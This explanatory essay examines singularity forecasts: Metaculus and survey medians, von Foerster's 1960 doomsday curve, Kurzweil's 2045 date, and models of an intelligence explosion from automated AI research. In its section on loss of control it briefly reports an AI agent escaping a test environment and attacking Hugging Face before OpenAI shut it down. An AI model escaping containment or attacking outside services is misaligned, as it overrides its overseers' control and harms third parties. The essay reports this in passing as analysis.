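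Forecasters have estimated some of these intervals. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asked Metaculus users to predict the time between a modest form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle a wide range of mental work, and the first superintelligent AI. Around October 2026, the median was 28.1 months, and the middle half of the combined forecast ran from 8.45 to 117 months (nearly ten years).

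Metaculus users also forecast what the world will be like five years after AGI. They put world economic growth at 7.41% a year, the chance that humans will be extinct at 1%, and the share of the US population in work at 39.7%. The middle half of the employment forecast runs from 17.7% to 55.6%, which covers anything from a moderate decline to the end of most paid work. Only 28 people answered that question, compared with about 1,900 who forecast the date of AGI. Those 28 evidently think they can predict something about the aftermath, but not much.

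### Three schools of thought

Much of the confusion about dates comes from mixing ideas from different theories. Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of singularity thought, each with a modest "core claim" and a much bolder "strong claim".

*Accelerating change* is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technological advances speed up later ones, so the future will bring more change than people expect from their own past. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when AI and other inventions will arrive.

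*Event horizon* is Vinge's school. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind, and far stranger than most science fiction. Its stronger claim, which the argument about Deep Blue is meant to establish, is that this future is highly unpredictable.

*Intelligence explosion* is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Its core claim is that smarter minds would set off Good's feedback loop. Its strong claim is that the loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off more than one further improvement of similar size. Intelligence would then rise rapidly, though not necessarily along a smooth curve, and reach superintelligence before meeting any physical limit.

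The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky argued that the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example was someone who uses Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, to make predictions about 2099, even though smarter-than-human AI arrives before then.

A forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to 2099 contradicts the strong event-horizon claim by predicting anything about that year. The forecast also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because Moore's law records how fast human engineers have improved chips. Suppose that smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2040 and does the same design work ten times as fast. The doubling time falls from two years to about ten weeks, so chips improve 32-fold in the first year instead of by 41%. Extending the old curve to 2099 makes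 sense only if smarter designers would not change the speed of design.

The event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools also conflict. If the future is absolutely unpredictable after smarter-than-human minds appear, nobody can know that those minds will keep improving themselves until they reach physical limits.

A forecaster can still use a smooth curve to date the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, as long as humans are doing the work that the curve describes. Extending the curve past that arrival contradicts the claim that the aftermath cannot be predicted. However, AI systems start to contribute to AI research before they surpass the people doing it, so the curve may become unreliable some years before the date it predicts.

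### What surveys ask instead

Survey researchers usually ask about a milestone instead of "the singularity". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The answers date from autumn 2023, so they are now historical. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is more recent and covers the eighth wave of a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* includes a median from participants in the project's forecasting exercise for 2025.

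| Event | Who answered | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers | AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 2116 |
| Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | AI experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
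| Most of an expert panel agrees that AGI exists | Superforecasters, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| AI is better than humans at every cognitive task | Participants in the 2025 exercise (AI Futures Project) | 2030 |
| First "weakly general" AI system | Users, about October 2026 (Metaculus) | September 2027 |
| First general AI system | Users, late 2026 (Metaculus) | April 2030 |

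The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 is the strangest in the table. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can presumably do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues told respondents in both cases to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted. The researchers often gave different versions of a question to different random groups, so the inconsistency may be between groups rather than within any one person's beliefs.

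Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they suggest several explanations. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particular surgeon may make full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have thought only of physical work when they read the word "occupation".

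A less noticeable change of wording also had a large effect. Some respondents gave the year by which they thought the event had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening. Others received fixed dates, usually ten, twenty and fifty years ahead, and gave a probability for each. For machines that can do every task, the median was 17 years ahead with the first version and 34 with the second. The researchers didn't know which version was more accurate, so they gave them equal weight, and the published median of 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

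The 2047 date is for the arrival of such machines, not for the singularity. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of their arrival, and an 80% chance within thirty. They gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at every profession within two years, and 60% within thirty. Metaculus users expect superintelligence to follow much sooner, although their question measures the time from a less capable AI.

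The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI is stricter in some ways and looser in others. The system has to be on sale, cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour, and outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A footnote to the same post uses a different standard, under which the system has to beat the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. An AI could pass one of these tests years before the other.

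The institute's 2050 median for experts' AGI forecasts assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition the institute leaves out of a heading that cites the date. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance, so the answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%). The experts put the 75% point of the conditional forecast at 2065, and interpolating between 2050 and 2065 gives an unconditional median of about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two separate answers.

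The institute has had trouble with wording before. In an earlier wave, it described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of its panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. The average expert's answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objected that these are different quantities. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think a majority will almost certainly not choose it. Another might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose it. The institute later corrected its report.

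The 2026 question avoids this mistake by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists. It still dates only the experts' agreement, which could come some time after AGI first exists.

Headlines often give the earliest date somebody considers possible. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in its headline that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Somebody who gives 2027 a 5% chance could agree and still have a median forecast of 2047.

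### What Metaculus users are forecasting

Metaculus users expect general AI about twenty years earlier than the institute's panel. Forecasting skill alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the panel's superforecasters gave nearly the same date as its AI experts. Metaculus users and the panel were also forecasting different events. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, Metaculus defines AGI as a single system that can pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and reach set scores on a broad exam of knowledge and on a collection of programming problems. The system doesn't have to do anyone's job, but AI that could do all the world's office work would not count until it could also assemble the model car.

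The median forecast for *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) has moved quickly. In October 2025 it was October 2033, eight years away. It was still 2033 in February 2026, but by late 2026 it was 15 April 2030, less than three and a half years away. The forecast for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) hardly moved, going from 17 October 2027 to 3 September 2027 over about a year.

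The resolution criterion may be one reason. To count as weakly general, a system has to pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a discontinued chatbot contest. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) closed in March 2025 with the result "Ambiguous". Once a test like this lapses, forecasters have to predict both when somebody will stage an acceptable replacement and when AI could pass it.

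Taken literally, the medians also imply that superintelligence will arrive before the first *general* AI system. If weakly general AI arrives in September 2027 and superintelligence follows 28.1 months later, superintelligence arrives in early January 2030, ten months before the November 2030 date that the same listing gave for general AI.

Someone who builds a chain of dates from separate Metaculus questions can therefore end up with a sequence that few forecasters would accept. The mismatch doesn't show that anyone made a mistake, because medians of separate forecasts don't simply add up, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,800 and 1,900 for the two dates.

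The choice of end point matters just as much. In October 2025, the median forecast gap between weak AGI and superintelligent AI was about 33 months. *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett, 2020) uses a superintelligent oracle as its end point, and its median was 22.4 months. Metaculus users forecast how long after AGI the world economy would first grow by 25% in a single year. The median was 3.36 years, but the lower quartile was minus 1.59 years, so forecasters gave at least a quarter of the probability to explosive growth starting before the site's conditions for AGI were met.

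### Has the singularity already begun?

Some of the people building AI think the date has passed. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In January 2026, Elon Musk said that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he also compared to an event horizon and called "a point of no return" (LaPresse, 2026). He also said that "2026 is the year of the Singularity" (Electrek, 2026). By the end of that month, he was calling a social network for AI agents "just the very early stages" of the singularity (Ma, 2026).

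Altman repeated the claim on a podcast in July. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said more cautiously that we are "in the foothills", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026).

Claims that a singularity has already happened, at least in part, are older than modern AI. In the 1998 email debate, Damien Sullivan argued that much of what people expected from a singularity had already happened, since companies could build things that no single person fully understood, such as a Boeing 747. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought one gentle version had happened centuries ago.

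Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had said what they meant by the term. Press accounts of Kurzweil's singularity also differ. Ma wrote in *Fortune* that it is the moment when human and artificial intelligence merge. Six months later, in the same magazine, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, described it as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict technological progress. We can therefore test the claim that a singularity has begun only against one definition at a time.

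**A point of no return.** Someone falling into a large black hole would notice nothing special as they crossed the event horizon. To say that we are past one is therefore to make a claim about the future, that there is no way back. Marcus denied this in the summer of 2026, writing that people could still shut AI off if they wanted to. On this reading, a successful worldwide pause would refute Altman and Musk, and a serious attempt that failed would support them. As long as nobody tries, the evidence is indirect.

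Altman claimed only a "larval version" of self-improvement, in which researchers use AI to help them build better AI. That was true, but it is weak evidence of a tipping point, because engineers have long used computers to design better computers. Axios reported in August 2026 that humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers. The tipping point into a self-sustaining feedback loop would be easier to recognise if AI companies withdrew people from this work and progress continued to accelerate. If they automated nearly all of it and progress stayed at its old pace, that would be strong evidence against such a loop.

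**Loss of control.** In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, accepted that escaping was part of a singularity, but said the AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. The agent was trying to complete a task people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. Jackson's test seems to measure independence more than intelligence, since a superintelligence that did exactly what people told it to do would fail the test even if it made a century's discoveries in a year.

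**Minds beyond the human level.** Marcus also used Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. By his count, AI in the summer of 2026 could do at most two of ten tasks that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. The tasks came from a bet he had made eighteen months earlier. The list makes the claim testable, but someone would have to keep repeating the count.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) defined the singularity as a boundary after which economic growth accelerates sharply, and devised tests for whether it was near. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of his work, describes two of them, which are whether productivity growth is speeding up and whether the share of income that goes to owners of capital is approaching 100%. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates similar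 tests every month in *Tracking the economic singularity*, and in July 2026 it found "no decisive evidence of transformation".

These tests could easily miss a feedback loop that had just started inside AI companies, because businesses take time to reorganise around new technology. The lab's series on interest rates might react sooner. People who expect to be much richer in a few years have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. Rates should therefore rise once enough people expect explosive growth, even before it begins, though those people could be wrong.

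If a singularity is the point past which nobody can foresee anything, Altman's essay is evidence that it hadn't begun in 2025. He predicted that systems able to work out "novel insights" would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. By August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI had told officials that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Altman's prediction for 2026 came true, which makes him look like a better forecaster but also makes it seem less likely that 2025 was the point where prediction became impossible.

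People can disagree about whether the singularity has begun even when they accept the same test. In *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, van Rooyen (2026) interviewed two South African experts who agreed on how to tell but reached different conclusions. Such disagreement is likely to continue if Altman is right that the singularity happens "bit by bit". He compared progress to a curve that looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. Every point on a smooth exponential curve looks like this, so seeming to be at the start of a steep rise is no evidence of having reached a special date.

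Historians may eventually choose a date for the singularity, but probably not the one people gave at the time. Metaculus' *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known* asks how many hours before the public announcement historians will decide that the first AGI came online. In 2024, the median of sixty forecasters was about 1,210 hours, or seven weeks, with a one-in-six chance of more than fourteen months. A gradual singularity could be harder to date than an AGI that somebody switches on, because it might not have a first day. In his 1998 list of scenarios, Vinge put the possibility that the singularity never happens in the same entry as the possibility that it "is not recognizable".

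## How does a growth curve give a singularity date?

Some forecasters have calculated a date by fitting a curve to past growth in population, economic output or computing power and extending it into the future. Certain curves reach infinity at a definite time, which is the event Sandberg listed under "infinite progress". If the curve never reaches infinity, the forecaster has to choose a level on it and calculate when growth will reach that level.

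### Why some curves reach infinity

Let x be whatever is growing, such as the number of people, and t the time in years. Many growth models have the form

dx/dt = c·x^(1+ε)

The left side, dx/dt, is the amount that x gains per year. On the right, c is a positive constant that scales the growth, and ε (the Greek letter epsilon) measures how strongly the percentage growth rate depends on x. Dividing both sides by x gives that rate, c·x^ε.

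If ε is 0, x^ε is always 1, and the growth rate stays at c however large x becomes. This is exponential growth, x = x₀·e^(ct), where x₀ is the size at the start and e is about 2.718. Something that grows by 2% a year doubles about every 35 years. The formula gives a finite size for every year, however distant, so it gives no singularity date.

If ε is above 0, the growth rate rises as x gets bigger. This is hyperbolic growth, and it takes three steps to find the blow-up date:

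1. Collect everything that involves x on one side: x^−(1+ε) dx = c dt.
2. Integrate (add up) both sides from the start, when t is 0 and x is x₀. The result is 1/x₀^ε − 1/x^ε = ε·c·t.
3. As x grows without limit, 1/x^ε shrinks to zero. That leaves 1/x₀^ε = ε·c·t, so x reaches infinity at t* = 1/(ε·c·x₀^ε) years after the start.

t* is 1 divided by the product of ε and the initial growth rate, c·x₀^ε. If x starts out growing by 2% a year and ε is 1, the blow-up comes after 50 years. If ε is 0.1, it comes after 500 years. If ε is negative, the growth rate falls as x gets bigger and there is no blow-up date.

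When ε is 1, doubling x also doubles its growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If growth starts at 2% a year, the first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5 and the next 6.25. The total never exceeds 50 years, however many doublings follow.

No real population or economy can double infinitely often, so its growth must deviate from the curve before the blow-up date, t*. That date is therefore an upper limit on how long the formula can hold. The equation doesn't determine how early it will fail or what will happen instead.

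### Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Doomsday*, published in *Science* on 4 November 1960. In it, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

Biologists usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth, because more animals have to compete for the same food. The population then follows an S-curve that levels off at a ceiling, as it does for fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in petri dishes. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might be an exception. People can communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population might be better at protecting its members from nature. Its growth rate would then rise with its size, making ε positive.

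To test this idea, they found 24 estimates of world population, ranging from the time of Christ to 1958, and checked that the estimates were independent of one another. The curve that fitted best was

N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and N goes to infinity. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an ε of about 1.01, so each doubling of the population roughly doubled its growth rate. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

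The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who called the exact day a joke and noted that von Foerster's paper gives an error of plus or minus five and a half years. The fitted range therefore ran from spring 2021 to spring 2032.

Von Foerster and colleagues also wrote that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Nobody actually made these forecasts, so they are not a record of improving accuracy. When the researchers ran the curve backwards, it put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. They acknowledged that their assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back.

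The paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had over the previous two thousand years. Von Foerster and his colleagues didn't want that to happen. They expected technology to keep feeding people, and joked that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They called for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. It would need to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. Their list of proposals included heavy taxes on larger families and one-way emigration into space.

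In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the 1960 paper with von Foerster, who had meant it as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act on population growth. Its last page supports this. Rocha also thinks the paper's larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. That is a good lesson to take from the episode, but the paper doesn't argue for it, and Rocha may be reading von Foerster's later ideas into it.

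### Why population left the curve

Anyone can check the formula by putting years into it.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% too low |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.1 billion | 13% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 3.4 times too high |

The formula predicted the population well for about three decades. According to Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, was even slightly higher than the formula predicted. When Willms added the data from 1960 onwards, the model no longer fitted, and he proposed curves that level off instead.

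The growth rate had departed from von Foerster's curve much earlier. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970, according to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). On the curve, the growth rate in any year is 0.99 divided by the number of years left until the predicted singularity, which gives 2.1% in 1980, 3.7% in 2000 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate was already falling by 1980, but the population had started out above the curve, and the curve did not overtake it until the 1990s. Anyone who checked only the population would have thought the formula was working for more than twenty years after growth stopped accelerating.

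A model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Johansen and Sornette describe, helps to explain what changed. In Kremer's model, more people have more ideas, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population. Better technology raises output, but the population always grows enough to keep output per person at subsistence level. The population's percentage growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, which gives the blow-up equation with ε equal to 1.

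In the second half of the twentieth century, gains in output increasingly made people richer instead of more numerous. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Cohen told *Newsweek* that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the equation but a little unfair to the paper, which recommended almost exactly that fall in the birth rate, although the fall happened largely without the peoplo-stat it proposed.

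Alexander (2019), in *1960*, calls this the cancellation of a singularity. He argues that slower population growth broke the loop in which people produced technology and technology supported more people. AI might restore the loop, because money could then buy more researchers even if wealth no longer leads to more children. If he is right, population data may be a poor guide to the date, because the new loop would run at a different speed.

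Demographers learned little when 13 November 2026 passed, because the forecast depended on a condition that had failed decades earlier. The paper's margin of error also extended well beyond that date. But even with the blow-up moved to 2032, the formula gives about 33 billion people for November 2026. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) puts the real figure at around 8.3 billion.

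Population growth would have fallen below the formula's prediction even if nobody had chosen to have a smaller family. Shendruk calculated that, under the formula, the population would be doubling every six months by the end of 2025. About half of all people are female, so the average woman or girl would have needed to bear two children in that time, which is shorter than a pregnancy. This argument shows that the population could not have become infinite, but nobody in 1960 could have used it to predict that growth would start to slow within about ten years.

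### Two later attempts

Physicists have continued to fit hyperbolic curves to population, with more data. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted 1/N, where N is the population, using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. If N = C/(t* − t), where C is a constant and t* is the blow-up date, then 1/N falls along a straight line and reaches zero at t*. The points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to such a line, which reaches zero in 2030, a few years after von Foerster's date.

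Yakovenko disagrees with the 1960 paper about how long this pattern lasted. Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted one curve to two thousand years. Yakovenko found roughly exponential growth until 3000 BCE, a gradual acceleration after that, and a sudden change around 1700, when the line for 1/N became about four times as steep. He attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. An equation fitted to the years before 1700 would have put the blow-up in 3130, so a forecaster at the time could have been wrong by eleven centuries even with correct arithmetic.

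After 2000, the points bend away from the line. Yakovenko explains this using the growth time, which is 1 divided by the growth rate. On a hyperbola with ε equal to 1, the growth time equals the number of years left before the blow-up, so it shrinks to 50 years when 50 years remain. He argues that it has to stop shrinking when it becomes comparable to a human life, because a population cannot renew itself much faster than that. In the curve he fits to the data, the growth time never falls below 64 years.

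This curve replaces the infinity with a peak of 8.23 billion people in 2030. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. DeGeurin's figure of 8.3 billion is already above Yakovenko's maximum, although Yakovenko fitted his curve to World Bank numbers, which are slightly lower than the UN's. He thinks a delay of a decade or two would not affect his main findings.

His account of why growth had to stop following the hyperbola is more convincing than his date for the peak. His curve is symmetrical, so the population has to fall after 2030 as fast as it rose before, to 5.8 billion by 2062. The population also has to peak in the year the old line reaches zero. Both features come from the formula he chose rather than from birth and death rates.

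Johansen and Sornette studied world population and world output over two thousand years, and stock market indices going back as far as 1790. They concluded that all were consistent with a singularity in 2052, plus or minus ten years.

The agreement is weaker than it sounds. A simple hyperbolic curve fitted to population gave 2078. They then added oscillations that speed up as the blow-up approaches, a pattern they had earlier reported seeing before stock market crashes, and the best fit moved to 2056. The range around 2052 came from repeating this fit on eight versions of the population data and setting aside the one that disagreed, whose data ended in 1970. The Dow Jones share index gave 2053, after they discarded most of the possible fits because some fitted values looked unreasonable. They didn't calculate a date from world output, but tried 2040, 2050 and 2060 and found that the curve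 fitted quite well with each.

The Dow Jones curve can be checked before 2052 because it also predicted that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in November 2021, which is fairly close for a forecast two decades old. It began 2026 at about 48,000, less than half the predicted level. Like von Foerster's formula, the curve was fairly accurate until it required very fast growth. Johansen and Sornette had warned that the curve would become unreliable closer to the singularity.

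They didn't expect infinite people or infinite wealth either. They interpreted the blow-up as a sign of an abrupt change to a new kind of growth, and suggested that the fall in population growth since 1970 meant the change had begun. Their scenarios ranged from a severe recession to an economy based on knowledge and the colonisation of other planets. This makes the forecast hard to test, because growth that stays on the curve supports it, growth that leaves the curve counts as the start of the change, and almost any large change around 2052 could count as the new kind of growth.

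### How Kurzweil gets 2045

Kurzweil's date of 2045 is probably the most famous prediction for the singularity. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he extended the exponential growth in the amount of computing that a dollar buys. He chose 2045 because he estimated that by the mid-2040s, the computing power added in a single year would be about a billion times that of all human brains, not because the curve becomes infinite at that date.

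Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, contrasts 1/(1−t), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1, with 2^t, which is finite for every t. A curve like 2^t therefore gives a date only if the forecaster chooses a threshold. The time to reach it is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings required. If computing power doubles every year, raising the threshold a thousandfold delays the date by only about ten years, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024.

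This makes the date less sensitive to the threshold than one might expect, but the choice still matters. Kurzweil expected the computing power added each year to match that of all human brains by the early 2030s. He didn't call that the singularity, because he thought intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. Someone who chose that threshold could use the same curve and get a date more than ten years earlier than his.

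The threshold also measures computing power, while the singularity is supposed to be about intelligence. Walsh uses Vinge's fast-thinking dog to argue that the two are different. He also notes that whether growth in intelligence looks explosive depends on the scale. On a scale where each step is a tenfold increase, exponential growth is a straight line. The line would still cross Kurzweil's threshold in 2045, but its shape would give no reason to think that year was special.

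Kurzweil's method has one clear advantage over a blow-up equation, which is that it doesn't require anything to become infinite, so the trend could in principle continue until the predicted date. Whether it does is an empirical question, as is how accurate Kurzweil's forecasts have been overall.

### Curves that look alike at first

A forecaster with noisy data may not be able to tell which kind of curve the data follow. Suppose three quantities start at 1 and grow by 2% a year at first. The first grows exponentially. The second grows hyperbolically with ε equal to 0.2, so it becomes infinite after 250 years. The third follows an S-curve with a ceiling of 20, and its growth rate shrinks as it approaches the ceiling.

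| Years after the start | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 2.62 |
| 100 | 7.39 | 12.9 | 6.03 |
| 200 | 54.6 | 3,125 | 15.6 |
| 250 | 148 | Infinite | 18.2 |

After 25 years, the highest of the three curves is less than 4% above the lowest. Von Foerster's population estimates differed from his curve by about 7%, so a forecaster could not tell the three curves apart with data of that quality. After 200 years, the hyperbolic quantity is 200 times as large as the one on the S-curve. To choose between the curves early, a forecaster needs to know something about the process, such as whether it has a ceiling and roughly where that ceiling is.

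Walsh gives an example of how AI could keep improving forever and still have a ceiling. If each generation of a system improves by only half as much as the one before, its intelligence will never more than double. The same arithmetic applies to a blow-up with ε equal to 1, except that the time for each doubling halves instead of the size of each improvement.

The physicist Theodore Modis has argued for an S-curve using data that Kurzweil charted in his book as evidence that change is accelerating. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) revisits a list of 28 milestones that Modis compiled from this data about twenty years earlier. The data came from thirteen sources, and the list runs from the Big Bang through the first stone tools and the Industrial Revolution to the internet.

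Modis assumed all the milestones were equally important. He measured the complexity each one added as 1 divided by the time until the next, so a milestone scores higher the sooner the next one follows. An exponential curve and an S-curve fitted these scores about equally well, except that the exponential was too high for the most recent milestone. The two curves gave very different dates for the next five milestones.

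| Milestone | Date from the S-curve | Date from the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis's exponential curve has a blow-up date because he counted time in milestones instead of years. The score slightly more than doubles with each milestone, so each gap between milestones is slightly less than half as long as the one before. The gaps add up to a finite total, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2021.

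Modis reports that none of the five milestones the exponential predicted has appeared, since nothing in the past 25 years compares with the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He concludes that change is now at its fastest and will soon begin to slow. Others might count modern AI as a milestone, and Modis allows that advances in AI could form part of the one due around 2033. But even if AI counts, four of the five are still missing, so his evidence against that particular curve is strong.

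His evidence for the S-curve is much weaker. His fit puts the latest milestone at 50.1% of the curve's final height, so he has no data from the half where change slows down. The list may also exaggerate the acceleration in both curves, because people find it easier to name important events from the past century than from the Stone Age.

Neither curve shows what the next milestones will be. One of Modis's sources, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, had suggested two without dating them: humans would devastate other species and the environment, and then humans would disappear. Modis notes that some scientists might assign these to 2033 and 2078. For 2078, he prefers teleportation or the creation of life.

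## How uncertain is a date that comes from a feedback loop?

Some researchers now model Good's feedback loop directly instead of fitting a curve to past population or output. In the modern version, AI systems do AI research and produce better AI systems, which then do more and better research. This leads to the same kind of blow-up equation as before, but its constants describe how research responds to effort, so people can try to measure them before the growth happens.

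*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) sets out this version in detail. Its 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, but has to wait for factories to produce better chips.

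They also estimate how many AI researchers a company could run. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and an AI system produces about 500,000 tokens in a run comparable to a researcher's working day. That is enough for 20 million AI researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the 500,000 figure is off by a factor of ten. The leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

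### The returns ratio

A larger workforce speeds up research, but ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues represent both effects in an equation that economists use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The constant λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour speeds up progress, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many researchers, so E is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

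dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

which is the blow-up equation with ε equal to λ − β. The *returns ratio*, r, is λ divided by β. If r is above 1, the extra labour more than makes up for the harder ideas, and progress accelerates towards a blow-up date. If r is exactly 1, software improves at a constant percentage rate. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though the workforce is growing.

Chan and colleagues illustrate this with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. When the software doubles in quality, the extra labour multiplies the pace of progress by 2.64, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2.01. Progress is then 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

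These 17 months start when AI has taken over all the research. Predicting a calendar date also requires predicting when that will happen, which adds to the uncertainties described below.

### How well is r known?

The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill's 2025 paper *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI. The 90% intervals were 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the last rules out a value below 1.

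The simplest way to estimate r is to compare the growth rates of software efficiency and research effort. If both have grown steadily, r is the number of times efficiency doubled for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson made such a comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the number of human researchers to measure effort. They concluded that software efficiency was probably growing faster than effort, which would put r above 1.

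Both growth rates are hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published in a subfield, which leaves out useful work in neighbouring ones. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly over the same period. Some software improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help much more when there is plenty of computing power. Crediting software with all of these gains makes r look too high, but most estimates also omit improvements made after a model's initial training, which makes r look too low.

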